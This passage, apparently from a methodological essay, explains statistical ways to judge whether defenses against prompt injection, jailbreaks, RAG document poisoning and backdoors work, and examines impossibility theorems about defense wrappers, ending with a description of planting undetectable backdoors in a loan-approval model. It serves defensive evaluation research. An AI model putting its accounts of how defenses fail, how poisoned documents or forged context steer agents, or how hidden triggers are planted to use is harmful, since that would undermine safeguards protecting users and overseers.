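A complete test can also give a different answer when repeated. Bounite and Iklassov found that one cause was a random Python setting that determined the order in which the agent saw its tools. Some agents preferred the first tool on the list. With the setting fixed, every repeat gave identical results, so the test looked very reliable. When the researchers changed only that setting, the outcomes of 59 of the 400 attacks on the undefended Llama-3.1-8B agent changed. Prompt sandwiching lowered attack success by 4.5 points with one value of the setting and 1.8 points with another.

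To get a better estimate, Bounite and Iklassov put the tools in eight random orders and ran the agent with and without the defense for each order. Attack success was lower with the defense all eight times, by an average of 4.8 points. If the defense did nothing, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance of all eight having the same sign would be 2 in 256, or about 0.008. The researchers tested two agents, so they doubled this to get an adjusted P value of 0.016.

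That is good evidence that the defense has some effect on this agent. It does not show whether the effect is large enough to matter, because Bounite and Iklassov tested for a difference, not for equivalence. They use "margin" to mean the largest change that a different random setting might explain, which was 25.8 points for single runs of this comparison. They note that a change within this margin does not mean there is no effect. In an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, an estimated reduction of 4.8 points would pass only if its upper bound were less than 0.2 points above the estimate.

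On the second agent, Qwen3.5-9B, attack success was 0.3 points higher with the defense, and the difference was not significant. The study did not set an equivalence margin, so it cannot establish that the defense has no effect, even though it appears to have none.

When an attack involves training, testers need to repeat the whole process, including the training. If they train one attacking LLM and use it on 200 goals, all 200 results depend on how well that one training run went. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) faced a similar problem with defenses that remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during a model's training. They counted each complete rerun, from planting the backdoor to applying the defenses, as one observation. When they found no clear difference, they reported the result as an interval, "never as a proven zero".

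### Two studies that fixed their margins in advance

Equivalence tests are still unusual in AI research, but two studies from 2026 show what they can and cannot establish. Neither study was designed to prove a security defense useless.

#### Two points for scaffolds

A *scaffold* is software that organizes a model's work, for example by giving it tools or splitting a task into parts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds make models less safe. Six models answered questions from four sets of tests, directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, unnecessary or missing refusals, and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear.

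Before collecting the data, Gringras registered 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to release a model. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the overall share of safe answers by about 0.8 points, with 90% intervals of 0.3 to 1.2 points for one and 0.3 to 1.4 for the other. Both effects were statistically significant but too small to matter by the registered standard. The third scaffold lowered the share by 7.3 points.

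The models answered the same questions in every condition, so Gringras calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing questions at random, each with all its answers. Treating the answers as independent would have widened the first interval to between a fall of 1.6 points and a rise of 0.1.

The overall results hid larger effects. When Gringras compared each scaffold with direct answers on each set of tests, only 4 of the 12 comparisons were equivalent within 2 points. In one of the two apparently harmless scaffolds, a second copy of the model criticizes the first one's answer. This scaffold lowered scores for bias by 7.6 points and raised scores for truthfulness by 4.1, and these changes partly canceled out. The third scaffold changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.2 points, but one model's score fell by 16.8 points and another's rose by 18.8.

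An equivalence test on an average supports a claim only about the average. A filter that halves attack success on one assistant and raises it on another could pass an equivalence test for the two combined, but removing it from the first assistant would still be a mistake. If a claim covers several models, the tester should report results for each one separately and make the sample large enough to do so.

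#### Seven points for poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), studies an LLM that answers questions about British building rules by looking them up in a collection of documents. An attacker adds false documents to change the answers to particular questions. One of the registered hypotheses was that the false documents would also make the system less accurate on questions the attacker had not targeted.

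The plan allowed a claim of equivalence within 7 points only if the clean control runs disagreed on at most 8.6% of questions, because with more disagreement the test would have less than 80% power. With 150 questions, no true difference, and 8.6% of outcomes changing by chance, the paired formula gives a standard error of √(0.086/150), or about 2.4 points. A two-sided test with 80% power needs a margin of about 2.93 standard errors (1.645 + 1.282), or 7 points.

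In the experiment, accuracy on the untargeted questions fell by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from a rise of 0.7 points to a fall of 9.1. The thesis correctly calls this inconclusive, because the attack may have no effect on these questions or may make one more answer in eleven wrong.

The thesis also includes a one-sided test of usefulness, called a *non-inferiority test*, which is a natural way to check a utility floor. To pass, a filter that favored documents from an official list had to lower accuracy on a clean collection by less than 5 points. The version used in the main experiments had an estimated loss of 0.0 points with an upper bound of 4.64, so it passed by 0.36 points. Another version lost 32 points and failed.

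After a system restart, 8 of 72 results changed, more than the five-item gain needed for significance in the thesis's paired tests. Yingyan He therefore ran each attack and its control in the same batch wherever a restart could have affected the comparison.

### The objection that such tests are too weak

Equivalence tests often fail to show equivalence even when there is no difference. In *Seeking evidence of absence*, a paper on checking the assumptions behind statistical models, Bilinski and Hatfield (2018) found that equivalence and non-inferiority tests keep false positives to the intended rate but have low power to rule out many departures from those assumptions that matter in practice. They suggested sensitivity analyses instead, which examine how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were wrong.

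A test can fail to show that a completely useless defense makes no difference. With 100 goals attacked with the defense and a separate 100 without it, a 95% attack success rate, and a margin of 5 percentage points, this would happen about half the time.

Returning to ordinary significance tests would not help, because under those tests a small, careless study is the most likely to find "no effect". Fitzgerald argues that researchers with imprecise estimates must concede that their results are inconclusive, which can be frustrating but is accurate. Economists often claim more. Fitzgerald reanalyzed the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics journals, and 36% to 63% of those estimates, depending on the method, failed equivalence tests with lenient margins.

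More data is also easier to get in computer security than in most fields. Deep and colleagues' automated attacker made 5,000 attempts in a single run, so a few hundred more goals may be easy to add. This reply is weaker when the attackers are people. Hiring experts to attack 235 goals on each side would be expensive, so researchers testing a claim that depends on human attackers may have to accept a wider margin or an exclusion bound.

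Testers can also adopt part of Bilinski and Hatfield's suggestion by reporting the verdict at several margins. Gringras planned to check margins of 1, 3 and 5 points as well as the main one. If a defense passes at 5 points and fails at 3, readers can see that the conclusion depends on the choice of margin.

Low power makes an equivalence test harder to pass, because noise widens the interval. It also makes a pass weaker evidence that the defense is useless. With 10% power, a useless defense passes 10% of the time and a defense whose effect is exactly at the margin passes 5% of the time, so a pass does little to tell them apart. With 80% power, a pass is sixteen times as likely for the useless defense as for the one at the margin. The thesis on building rules is therefore reasonable in saying that a pass should not count as equivalence if the control runs disagreed on too many questions, but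 it is wrong to attribute such a pass to insufficient power.

### Could the test have found a difference?

Researchers who run clinical trials have long worried about another problem, which a larger sample cannot fix. Suppose a company compares its new antidepressant with an established one, and patients in both groups improve equally. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have worked in this trial because the patients were only mildly ill, many skipped their pills, or the staff rated their moods carelessly.

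Careless work in a trial can blur the difference between treatments. This usually hurts a company trying to show that its drug is better, but it can help one trying to show that its drug is equivalent to an established drug. A trial therefore needs *assay sensitivity*, which is the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The most direct way to show this is to give a third group a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effective drug. When a placebo would be unethical, as with a dangerous infection, researchers have to rely on earlier trials in which the established drug reliably worked, and argue that the new trial's conditions are similar enough.

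A test of a defense already has the equivalent of a placebo, because one side has no defense. It may still lack a treatment known to work, the role that Zheng and colleagues' detector played. The tester must also check that the defense is running. If a mistake in the settings keeps it from ever switching on, attack success will be the same on both sides, and more attempts will narrow the interval around zero. Even 10,000 attempts would not show whether the defense works when it is on.

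The effect of the defense known to work should be close in size to the margin, because a test that detects a reduction of 26 points may still miss one of 5. Bounite and Iklassov checked whether their method could detect small effects by planting them in their recorded results, changing a random set of attacks to failures on one side of the comparison. With six runs per side, their method detected a planted effect of 3 points in all 2,000 simulated comparisons, while a standard test on one run per side detected it in 29.5%. This check shows that the statistics can detect a small effect, but it would not reveal a defense that was switched off or a judge that scored replies badly.

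Errors by an LLM judge can make a defense look less effective than it is. With *t* and *f* again as the shares of true successes and of failures that the judge counts as successes, the formula in the previous section gives

Expected measured reduction = (*t* − *f*) × true reduction

provided that the error rates are the same on both sides. For the judging system in *AI Security Leaderboard*, *t* − *f* is 0.741. A true reduction of 6.5 points would appear as 4.8. A tester with a margin of 5 points and a very large sample could then call the defense ineffective, although its true effect is above the margin. The remedy is to divide the upper bound by 0.741 before comparing it with the margin, and to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well.

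In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. The score was the chance that a model's report would rank an altered run above an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored about 50.07%, and an equivalence test put their advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. To check that the experiment could detect the ability, Ferrara gave the same task to a model trained to notice such changes, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

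Even then, the result held only for the answers that the test scored. One of the eight models gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it was less confident when its activity had been altered, and its confidence ranked altered and unaltered runs correctly 64.7% of the time. A test of a defense can miss an effect in the same way. If attackers reach 95% of their goals with or without the defense, it is ineffective by that measure, even if it makes each success take ten times as long.

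## Reasoning from the defenses tested to those not tested

Each test described so far evaluates one defense. The claim that no defense works covers every defense in the set, including any that nobody has tested. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a defense fails if attackers can reach at least half of their goals within the budget, and works otherwise.

### Combining the verdicts on tested defenses

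Suppose testers attack twelve defenses and try 200 goals against each. To show at the 5% level that a defense fails, they need to reach at least 113 of the 200 goals, because they would reach that many less than 5% of the time if the attack's true success rate were below one half.

To claim that all twelve defenses fail, testers can accept a 5% risk of error in each test and do not need a stricter standard because there are twelve. Suppose the seventh defense works, so the claim is false. The testers will wrongly announce that all twelve fail only if they get the seventh one wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time, whatever mistakes they make about the other eleven.

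Statisticians call this the *intersection-union principle*. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proves it and applies it to upholstery fabric, which has to meet standards for strength, colorfastness and fire resistance. A buyer who tests each property at the 5% level, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test, has at most a 5% risk of accepting fabric that doesn't meet all the standards. The tests don't have to be independent, which helps in security, where testers often use the same attacking LLM and judge for every defense.

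The risk approaches 5% only when one defense barely works and attackers easily beat all the others, and it is much smaller in most other cases. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a paper on planning experiments with several outcomes, gives the example of two independent tests of effects that don't exist. The chance that both come out significant is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

This caution reduces power. Suppose all twelve defenses fail, and each test independently has a 90% chance of showing it. The chance that all twelve tests succeed is then 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 28%. With 44 defenses, it is about 1%. To have an 80% chance of twelve successes, the testers need 98.2% power in each test, which takes about 63% more goals per defense than 90% power does.

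*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions that testing each defense at a more lenient level than 5% can also recover power. But that weakens the evidence about each defense, and a company that uses only the seventh cares mainly about the seventh test.

Testers can also make a weaker claim, such as that at least ten of the twelve defenses fail. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017), which is about how to show that one language program beats another on many datasets, describes a test for claims that at least a chosen number of effects are real. If the claim about ten defenses is false, at least three defenses work. If exactly three work, the testers can get ten significant results only by being wrong about at least one of those three, so they can keep the total risk at 5% by testing each defense at a third of that, about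 1.7%. The same level is strict enough if more than three work. In the example, the chance of success rises from 28% to about 52%, even though each test is stricter. However, the claim no longer covers all twelve defenses.

Someone who wants to show that *at least one* of the twelve works does need a correction. If none of the twelve works, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each defense must then pass at the 0.42% level. With 200 goals, a defense would pass only if attackers reached no more than 80 of them, instead of no more than 87. A defense that held them to 85 would pass if it were the only one tested, or if the testers had chosen it beforehand, but not if they picked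 it afterwards as the best of twelve.

### What a sample without a working defense can show

If an attack defeats all twelve defenses tested, this shows that none of them works against it. To conclude anything about other defenses, a tester needs a reason to expect the results to carry over, and the simplest way to get one is to choose the tested defenses at random from the full set.

Imagine a very large pool of defenses in which a share *w* works. A tester draws *n* of them at random and correctly finds that none works. The chance of this result is (1 − *w*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest share that the data do not rule out, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

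(1 − *w*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *w* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn doctors not to conclude from such a trial that a drug is harmless. They also calculate how many patients a trial would need. One cancer drug damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the trial can show with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%, but not that it is close to zero.

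The *rule of three* approximates the 95% bound as roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *w*, the logarithm of 1 − *w* is about −*w*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

The table applies both formulas to the eight defenses tested by Zhan and colleagues, the twelve tested by Nasr and colleagues, and the 44 in the SaTML contest. It counts every one as a failure. The last row shows how many defenses would bring the bound down to 1%.

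| Random draws, none working | Share that could still work | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Even with ideal sampling, twelve failures are compatible with a pool in which more than one defense in five works. If more defenses are tested and all fail, the upper bound on the share that work falls, but it never reaches zero, as it would have to for the results to prove that no defense works.

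A finite list is different, because a tester can test everything on it. *Missing data as data* makes this point about crime reports. If 99% of a city's residents say that nobody has burgled them, that is much better evidence that the city has no burglaries than the same answer from 10%. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists 41 defenses against prompt injection. If a tester drew twelve of them at random and all failed, up to seven of the other 29 could still work, by the same 5% standard. If the tester drew 36 and all failed, at most one of the remaining five could. Testing all 41 would settle the claim for the list, but not for defenses published later.

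*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial found none. The same question applies to a search for working defenses. Testers may record a working defense as a failure if they set it up badly or if their judge counts harmless replies as successful attacks. The formula doesn't account for such errors.

### Why the tested defenses are not random draws

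The researchers in these studies did not choose defenses at random, and the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke look quite unlike a random sample of published defenses. Ten of the twelve defend against prompt injection, and only one of those ten, MELON, controls what the assistant does. In the survey, 16 of the 41 defenses do this. Ten defenses drawn at random from the survey would include about four of that kind on average, and one or none only about 3% of the time.

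The defenses also resemble one another. Nasr and colleagues point out that developers built three of the four filters the same way, by training a small language model called BERT on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner helped develop both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped develop StruQ, was one of the main contributors to the study that broke it.

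Similar defenses probably have similar weaknesses, so a second failure in the same group adds less information than the first. If defenses in the same group always worked or failed together, the twelve tests would amount to only four draws, one for each group. The share of groups that could still work would then be 1 − 0.05<sup>1/4</sup>, or 53%, rather than 22%. The correct figure is probably between these two, but nobody has measured where.

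The way defenses are chosen for testing can bias the result in either direction. A published defense has usually done well in its developers' own tests, so it may be better than the average idea. If so, its failure is a worse sign for the rest than the failure of a randomly chosen defense would be. But testers tend to choose defenses that they can run and that suit their attacks, which is why CaMeL is not among the twelve. A sample chosen that way will contain too few working defenses.

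Future defenses are the hardest to cover, since a sample of today's defenses can't include them and their developers will know about the earlier failures. For example, image classifiers trained on fixed sets of attacks soon failed against attackers who adapted. Later developers generated new attacks against the classifier throughout its training. Nasr and colleagues describe this as the only form of training on attacks that has given meaningful robustness, and then only against the types of attack used in training. Predicting how the later method would do from the early failures alone would have been too pessimistic.

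### How probable the universal claim becomes

The bound gives the largest share of working defenses compatible with the data, but not the probability that *no* defense works. Estimating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, which starts with a *prior* (the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the data) and updates it as results come in.

Apart from Thomas Bayes's own work, the oldest method of this kind comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) explains the method and its main difficulty. Applied to defenses, the method starts by treating every possible share of failing defenses, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. If the share is *s*, the chance that *n* defenses in a row fail is *s*<sup>*n*</sup>, and averaging this over all values of *s* gives 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of twelve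 failures in a row is therefore 1/13, and the probability of thirteen is 1/14. After twelve failures, the chance that the next defense also fails is 1/14 divided by 1/13, which is 13/14, or about 93%.

By the same reasoning, the chance that the next twelve defenses all fail is 1/25 divided by 1/13, or 13/25 (52%). For the next hundred it is 13/113, or about 12%. The probability falls toward zero as the series gets longer, and is exactly zero for an endless series.

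More data would not help. Wagenmakers and colleagues give the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2014, computers had checked every even number up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> without finding an exception, yet Laplace's method still gives the conjecture a probability of zero. The prior spreads its probability over a continuous range of shares, so any single share, including exactly 100%, starts with a probability of zero. This prior therefore rules out the universal claim about defenses before any are tested.

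In 1932, the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving the universal claim a probability of its own. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that all defenses fail and spreads the other 90% evenly over the possible shares. If all defenses fail, twelve failures in a row are certain. Otherwise they have a probability of 1/13. The results are therefore thirteen times as likely if the claim is true, and the odds in its favor rise from 1:9 to 13:9, which is a probability of 59%. After 44 failures, the odds are 45:9, or 83%. In general, if *p* is the starting probability,

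Probability after *n* failures = *p*(*n* + 1) / (*pn* + 1)

This reader also expects more failures than Laplace's method predicts. After twelve defenses have failed, the reader puts the chance that the next twelve all fail at about 80%, compared with 52% under Laplace's method.

The answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions, including the starting probability and, less obviously, what the reader expects if the claim is false. Spreading the probability evenly implies that, on average, half of all defenses would work. Most people who doubt the universal claim would instead say that nearly all defenses fail and a few work. The last two rows of the table use a version of the calculation from Wagenmakers and colleagues that allows for such beliefs.

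| Starting probability that all fail | Average share expected to fail if some work | After 12 failures | After 44 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% | 12% | 31% |
| 10% | 50% | 59% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 93% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 21% | 40% |
| 10% | 99% | 11% | 14% |

In the bottom row, 44 failures barely raise the probability that no defense works. Someone who thinks that about one defense in a hundred works would expect a long run of failures anyway, so the run is weak evidence that none works. A tester who reports this probability should therefore state both assumptions and show how the result changes with them. All these figures also depend on the tested defenses being representative of the rest, so the problems of selection and similarity apply here too. A single working defense would reduce the probability to zero in every row.

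#### What a reason adds

The reader can't determine from the failures alone whether to start from 1% or 50%. In 1847, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan pointed out that Laplace's calculation is for someone who knows nothing except the observed cases. If 100 cases have fitted a rule and 1,000 remain, the calculation gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining cases fitting. De Morgan conceded that this was "at variance with all our notions", and explained that people usually have other grounds for expecting a rule to hold. He regarded the calculated probabilities as minimums, which other knowledge could raise.

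The statistician Harold Jeffreys similarly set aside some prior probability for the case where a population is "homogeneous on account of some general rule", according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008).

For prompt injection, the general rule might be David C's proposal that an LLM has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A reader who finds this convincing can reasonably start with a high probability that every defense that relies on an LLM to tell the two apart will fail. But the rule gives no reason to expect failure from a defense that removes the assistant's permission to send email. An explanation therefore affects both how probable the claim is and which defenses it can reasonably cover, while a count of failures cannot establish which defenses the claim covers.

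The twelve failures are only partial evidence for a common cause. Nasr and colleagues report that most of their attacks on the specially trained models impersonated system prompts, while many that got past the filters did not look harmful. Both patterns could result from the weakness that David C describes, or from separate faults that developers might repair one at a time. A researcher could try to distinguish these explanations by building a defense that removes the suspected cause and seeing whether attacks on it still succeed. Someone who arrived at an explanation by studying the twelve failures should not use it to justify a high prior and then count the same failures again as evidence.

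### Estimating how many kinds of defense are missing

A tester who has broken every known kind of defense may want to know how likely the next defense is to be of a new kind. Ecologists face a similar question when they estimate how many species they have yet to find, and they often use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good later published.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

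Number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose an ecologist catches 100 butterflies, and 15 of them are each the only one of its species in the net. The estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 15%, because if each of the 100 in turn had been the last one caught, it would have been a new species in 15 cases.

*STADS* (2018) applies this method to software testing, in which one program may test another on millions of automatically generated inputs to find faults. The "species" are different behaviors of the software. If a million inputs have produced 20 behaviors exactly once each, the chance that the next input produces a new one is about 0.002%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared so far, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, since an error would be a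 new behavior.

For the twelve defenses, the method wrongly estimates a zero chance that the next defense will be of a new kind. Nasr and colleagues sorted the twelve into groups of three, three, four and two. No group has only one member, so the estimate is 0/12. But limits on permissions, human approval and account bans are other kinds of defense that already exist, and none of them is among the twelve.

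The estimate fails because the researchers chose the groups and then picked at least two examples of each. An ecologist who chose to collect three butterflies from each of four familiar species would also find no species represented only once, however many other species lived in the field. The method works only if common kinds turn up often and rare kinds seldom without anyone choosing how many of each to include.

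The estimate also depends on how the researchers group the defenses. If MELON moves out of its group, as it does in Wang and colleagues' scheme, it and Data Sentinel are each the only member of their group, and the estimate rises from zero to 2/12, or 17%. If every defense is its own group, the estimate is 100%.

Twelve observations would be too few even with random sampling and agreed categories. *STADS* cites a proof that the average squared error of the estimate is less than 1/*n* for *n* observations. The typical error is therefore below 0.1 percentage points for a million inputs, but for twelve defenses the proof only limits it to less than 29 points.

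A tester could use the method more sensibly by fixing the categories first and then drawing a large random sample from a long list of defenses. This would give an estimate of how likely the next defense drawn from the list is to fall in a category the sample missed. The estimate would not apply to defenses not yet invented, because they are not on the list.

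## Proving that no defense of a given kind can work

An impossibility theorem can cover defenses that nobody has invented yet, because it starts from a definition instead of a sample of tested defenses. If the proof is correct, every defense that meets the definition fails, but the theorem does not apply to a defense that violates any of its conditions.

A well-known example from geometry is Pierre Wantzel's 1837 proof that no method can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The proof applies only to those tools. It doesn't rule out a method, usually credited to Archimedes, that uses a straightedge with two marks on it.

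A reader can check what an impossibility theorem about security covers in four steps:

1. Find the definition of a defense. It should state what the defense can see, what it can change and how much computing power it has.
2. Find the definition of failure. Sometimes a single bad input is enough, even if no attacker could find it.
3. List every assumption, including those about the model and the data.
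4. Look for a real defense that the definition or the assumptions exclude.

Herley warns that proofs of security rest on assumptions about attackers, and proofs of insecurity rest on assumptions about defenders too.

### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study *wrappers*, which rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They treat prompts as points in a space where similar prompts lie close together. A function *f* gives each prompt *x* a risk score, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper *D* turns the prompt *x* into the prompt *D*(*x*). A developer might want a wrapper with three properties:

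- It is *continuous*, so a small enough change to a prompt makes only a small change to the rewritten prompt.
- It is *utility-preserving*, so it leaves every safe prompt exactly as it was.
- It is *complete*, so every rewritten prompt has a risk score below τ.

The theorem is that no wrapper has all three. It assumes that risk varies continuously, that some prompts score below τ and others above it, and that the space is *connected*, which means that it does not fall into separate pieces. (There is also a technical condition that ordinary geometric spaces meet.)

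Some prompt *z* must lie at the edge of the safe region, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, because otherwise the safe prompts would form a separate piece of the space. Since risk is continuous, the risk of *z* is exactly τ. The wrapper leaves all the safe prompts around *z* unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave *z* unchanged. The wrapper's output for *z* therefore has a risk of τ, which is not below τ, so the wrapper is not complete.

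#### A case small enough to work through

Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its risk equals that number, and the threshold is 0.5. Here are two wrappers that leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged.

| Original prompt | Lower it to 0.5 if it is higher | Replace it with 0 if it is 0.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

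The wrapper in the middle column, min(*x*, 0.5), is continuous. It fails only because its riskiest outputs score exactly 0.5 and the theorem requires scores below 0.5. If 0.5 counted as safe, it would succeed on every prompt. The wrapper in the last column succeeds even by the strict standard. The theorem does not apply to it because it is discontinuous, treating 0.4999 and 0.5 very differently. Bhatt and colleagues use this wrapper to show that their theorem needs continuity. A blocklist is discontinuous in much the same way, since changing one word can determine whether it blocks a message.

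A developer could also use min(*x*, 0.49), which is continuous and makes every output strictly safe. It breaks the rule about leaving safe prompts alone, but only for prompts with a risk between 0.49 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for wrappers that nearly follow this rule. If the wrapper changes the risk of safe prompts by at most 0.01, some prompt still comes out with a risk of at least 0.49, which few developers would worry about.

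A continuous wrapper can still fail even if the threshold itself counts as safe. Suppose the prompts fill a disk, and the unsafe ones form a round patch in the middle. A continuous wrapper that leaves everything outside the patch unchanged cannot move the whole patch to the patch's edge, just as a drum's skin can't be pushed onto its rim without tearing. The wrapper therefore turns some prompts into strictly unsafe ones. The example with numbers is unusually easy for the defender by comparison, although a discontinuous wrapper would still work on the disk.

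#### The stronger theorem

Bhatt and colleagues also give a condition under which a continuous wrapper leaves a whole region of prompts above the threshold. It involves three quantities:

- *K* limits how much the wrapper can stretch distances. Two prompts that start a distance *d* apart end up at most *Kd* apart.
- ℓ is the largest change in risk, per unit of distance, over all the moves that the wrapper makes.
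- *G* is the rate at which risk rises from the edge prompt *z* in some direction.

Take a prompt *x* at distance *d* from *z*. Because the wrapper leaves *z* in place, it puts *x* no more than *Kd* from *z*, and so moves *x* by at most (*K* + 1)*d*. That can lower its risk by at most ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*. The prompt therefore remains unsafe if

*f*(*x*) > τ + ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*

and such prompts exist whenever *G* > ℓ(*K* + 1).

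In the numerical example, risk rises at a rate of 1 everywhere, so *G* is 1, and ℓ is 1 for any wrapper that moves any prompt. *K* is at least 1, because safe prompts stay as far apart as they were. The condition would require 1 to be greater than 2, so the stronger theorem doesn't apply. In general, it applies only if risk rises steeply in one direction while the wrapper moves prompts in directions where risk changes slowly. A sensible developer would try to move prompts in directions where risk falls steeply, but this may be impossible if the wrapper has to preserve a prompt's meaning.

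The experiments illustrate how narrow the condition is. Bhatt and colleagues sorted prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo onto a grid by how indirect each request was and how much it appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. To meet the condition with a wrapper that changed prompts, they built one that moved them almost at a right angle (89.5 degrees) to the direction in which risk fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. Their live tests on three grids used a wrapper that changes nothing, for which the theorem predicts only that unsafe prompts stay unsafe.

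They also tried discontinuous wrappers that could move a prompt a limited number of steps across the grid.

| Greatest move allowed | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|
| No move | 66 |
| 1 step | 55 |
| 3 steps | 29 |
| 5 steps | 3 |
| 8 steps | 0 |

These results are consistent with the theorem, which does not cover discontinuous wrappers. They are not evidence that a real defense would work, because moving a point on a grid is much easier than rewriting a prompt to be harmless while still doing what an honest user wanted.

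#### What the computer check establishes

Bhatt and colleagues checked the roughly 360 theorems in their theory with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, so the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Lean does not check whether real prompts, or anything at all, satisfy those assumptions. The files still contain an earlier version of the stronger theorem, which replaces ℓ with the steepest rate at which risk rises anywhere. No prompt can meet that version's condition, because its risk would have to rise faster than the steepest rate. Lean still accepts the theorem, because any statement about every member of an empty set is true.

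#### Real defenses outside the theorem

Real prompts are strings of text, and no string lies halfway between "yes" and "no", so on their own they form a space of separate points, which is not connected. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of scored prompts fits some continuous risk function on a connected space, and that the theorem holds for every such function. That is correct, but the prompt *z* at which a wrapper fails may lie between texts, and a wrapper only has to handle text that somebody can send.

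They also prove a result for finite sets that needs no continuity. If a complete wrapper turns an unsafe prompt into a safe one, and leaves that safe prompt alone when a user sends it, two different prompts produce the same output. A complete, utility-preserving wrapper must therefore lose information. It can still be a successful defense, as a wrapper that turned every attack into "Hello" would be. But Bhatt and colleagues point out that any system for recording attacks has to see the prompt before the wrapper changes it.

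They are explicit about what else the theorem leaves out:

- training the model to behave safely, or changing its architecture;
- blocklists, classifiers and other discontinuous defenses;
- filters on the model's output, combinations of defenses and human review;
- systems that adjust their threshold;
- systems that may reject or redirect a prompt.

This excludes most of the defenses people use. Of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke, the theorem could cover at most the three that add or rearrange text in the prompt. The subtitle of the paper containing the theorem, "Why Prompt Injection Defense Wrappers Fail?", suggests a broader result, and its introduction states that classifiers which flag suspicious prompts have the same structure as a wrapper.

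The theorem's definition of failure is also much stricter than testers'. One prompt at the threshold is enough, even if an attacker could not find it in 500 attempts or in a lifetime. Bhatt and colleagues advise developers to set the threshold where borderline behavior is harmless, such as a polite refusal. On one of their grids, the riskiest response from GPT-5 Mini scored exactly 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, that model has no unsafe prompts, so the theorem does not apply.

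### Two other limits on stopping prompt injection

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) addresses the weakness that David C describes. LLMs convert instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation. The paper proves that no mechanism working only within that shared representation can guarantee that an attacker's text will never control the model. The proof assumes that some change to the input could affect control, which is true of all but unusual models. Known attacks have succeeded on all major models, which supports the assumption for existing models. The paper describes the result as "an impossibility of *perfect* prevention" and recommends sandboxing and limits on privileges, which work outside the representation, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

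Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack that relies on false context without also blocking some legitimate messages. An attacker can forge facts, such as an approval, or influence the assistant's judgment of what is appropriate, for example by saying that an important client has been waiting since Monday for a meeting confirmation. The argument is mostly informal, because mathematics cannot determine which social norms make an action appropriate, but in an appendix they prove the part they could formalize.

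Here a defense fails if it lets through one attack or blocks one legitimate message. An assistant that stopped every attack but refused one legitimate message in a thousand would fail, even though it would easily exceed a utility floor of 90%.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone could misuse a backdoor, or hidden trigger, with the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves it. It can then sell this service to applicants.

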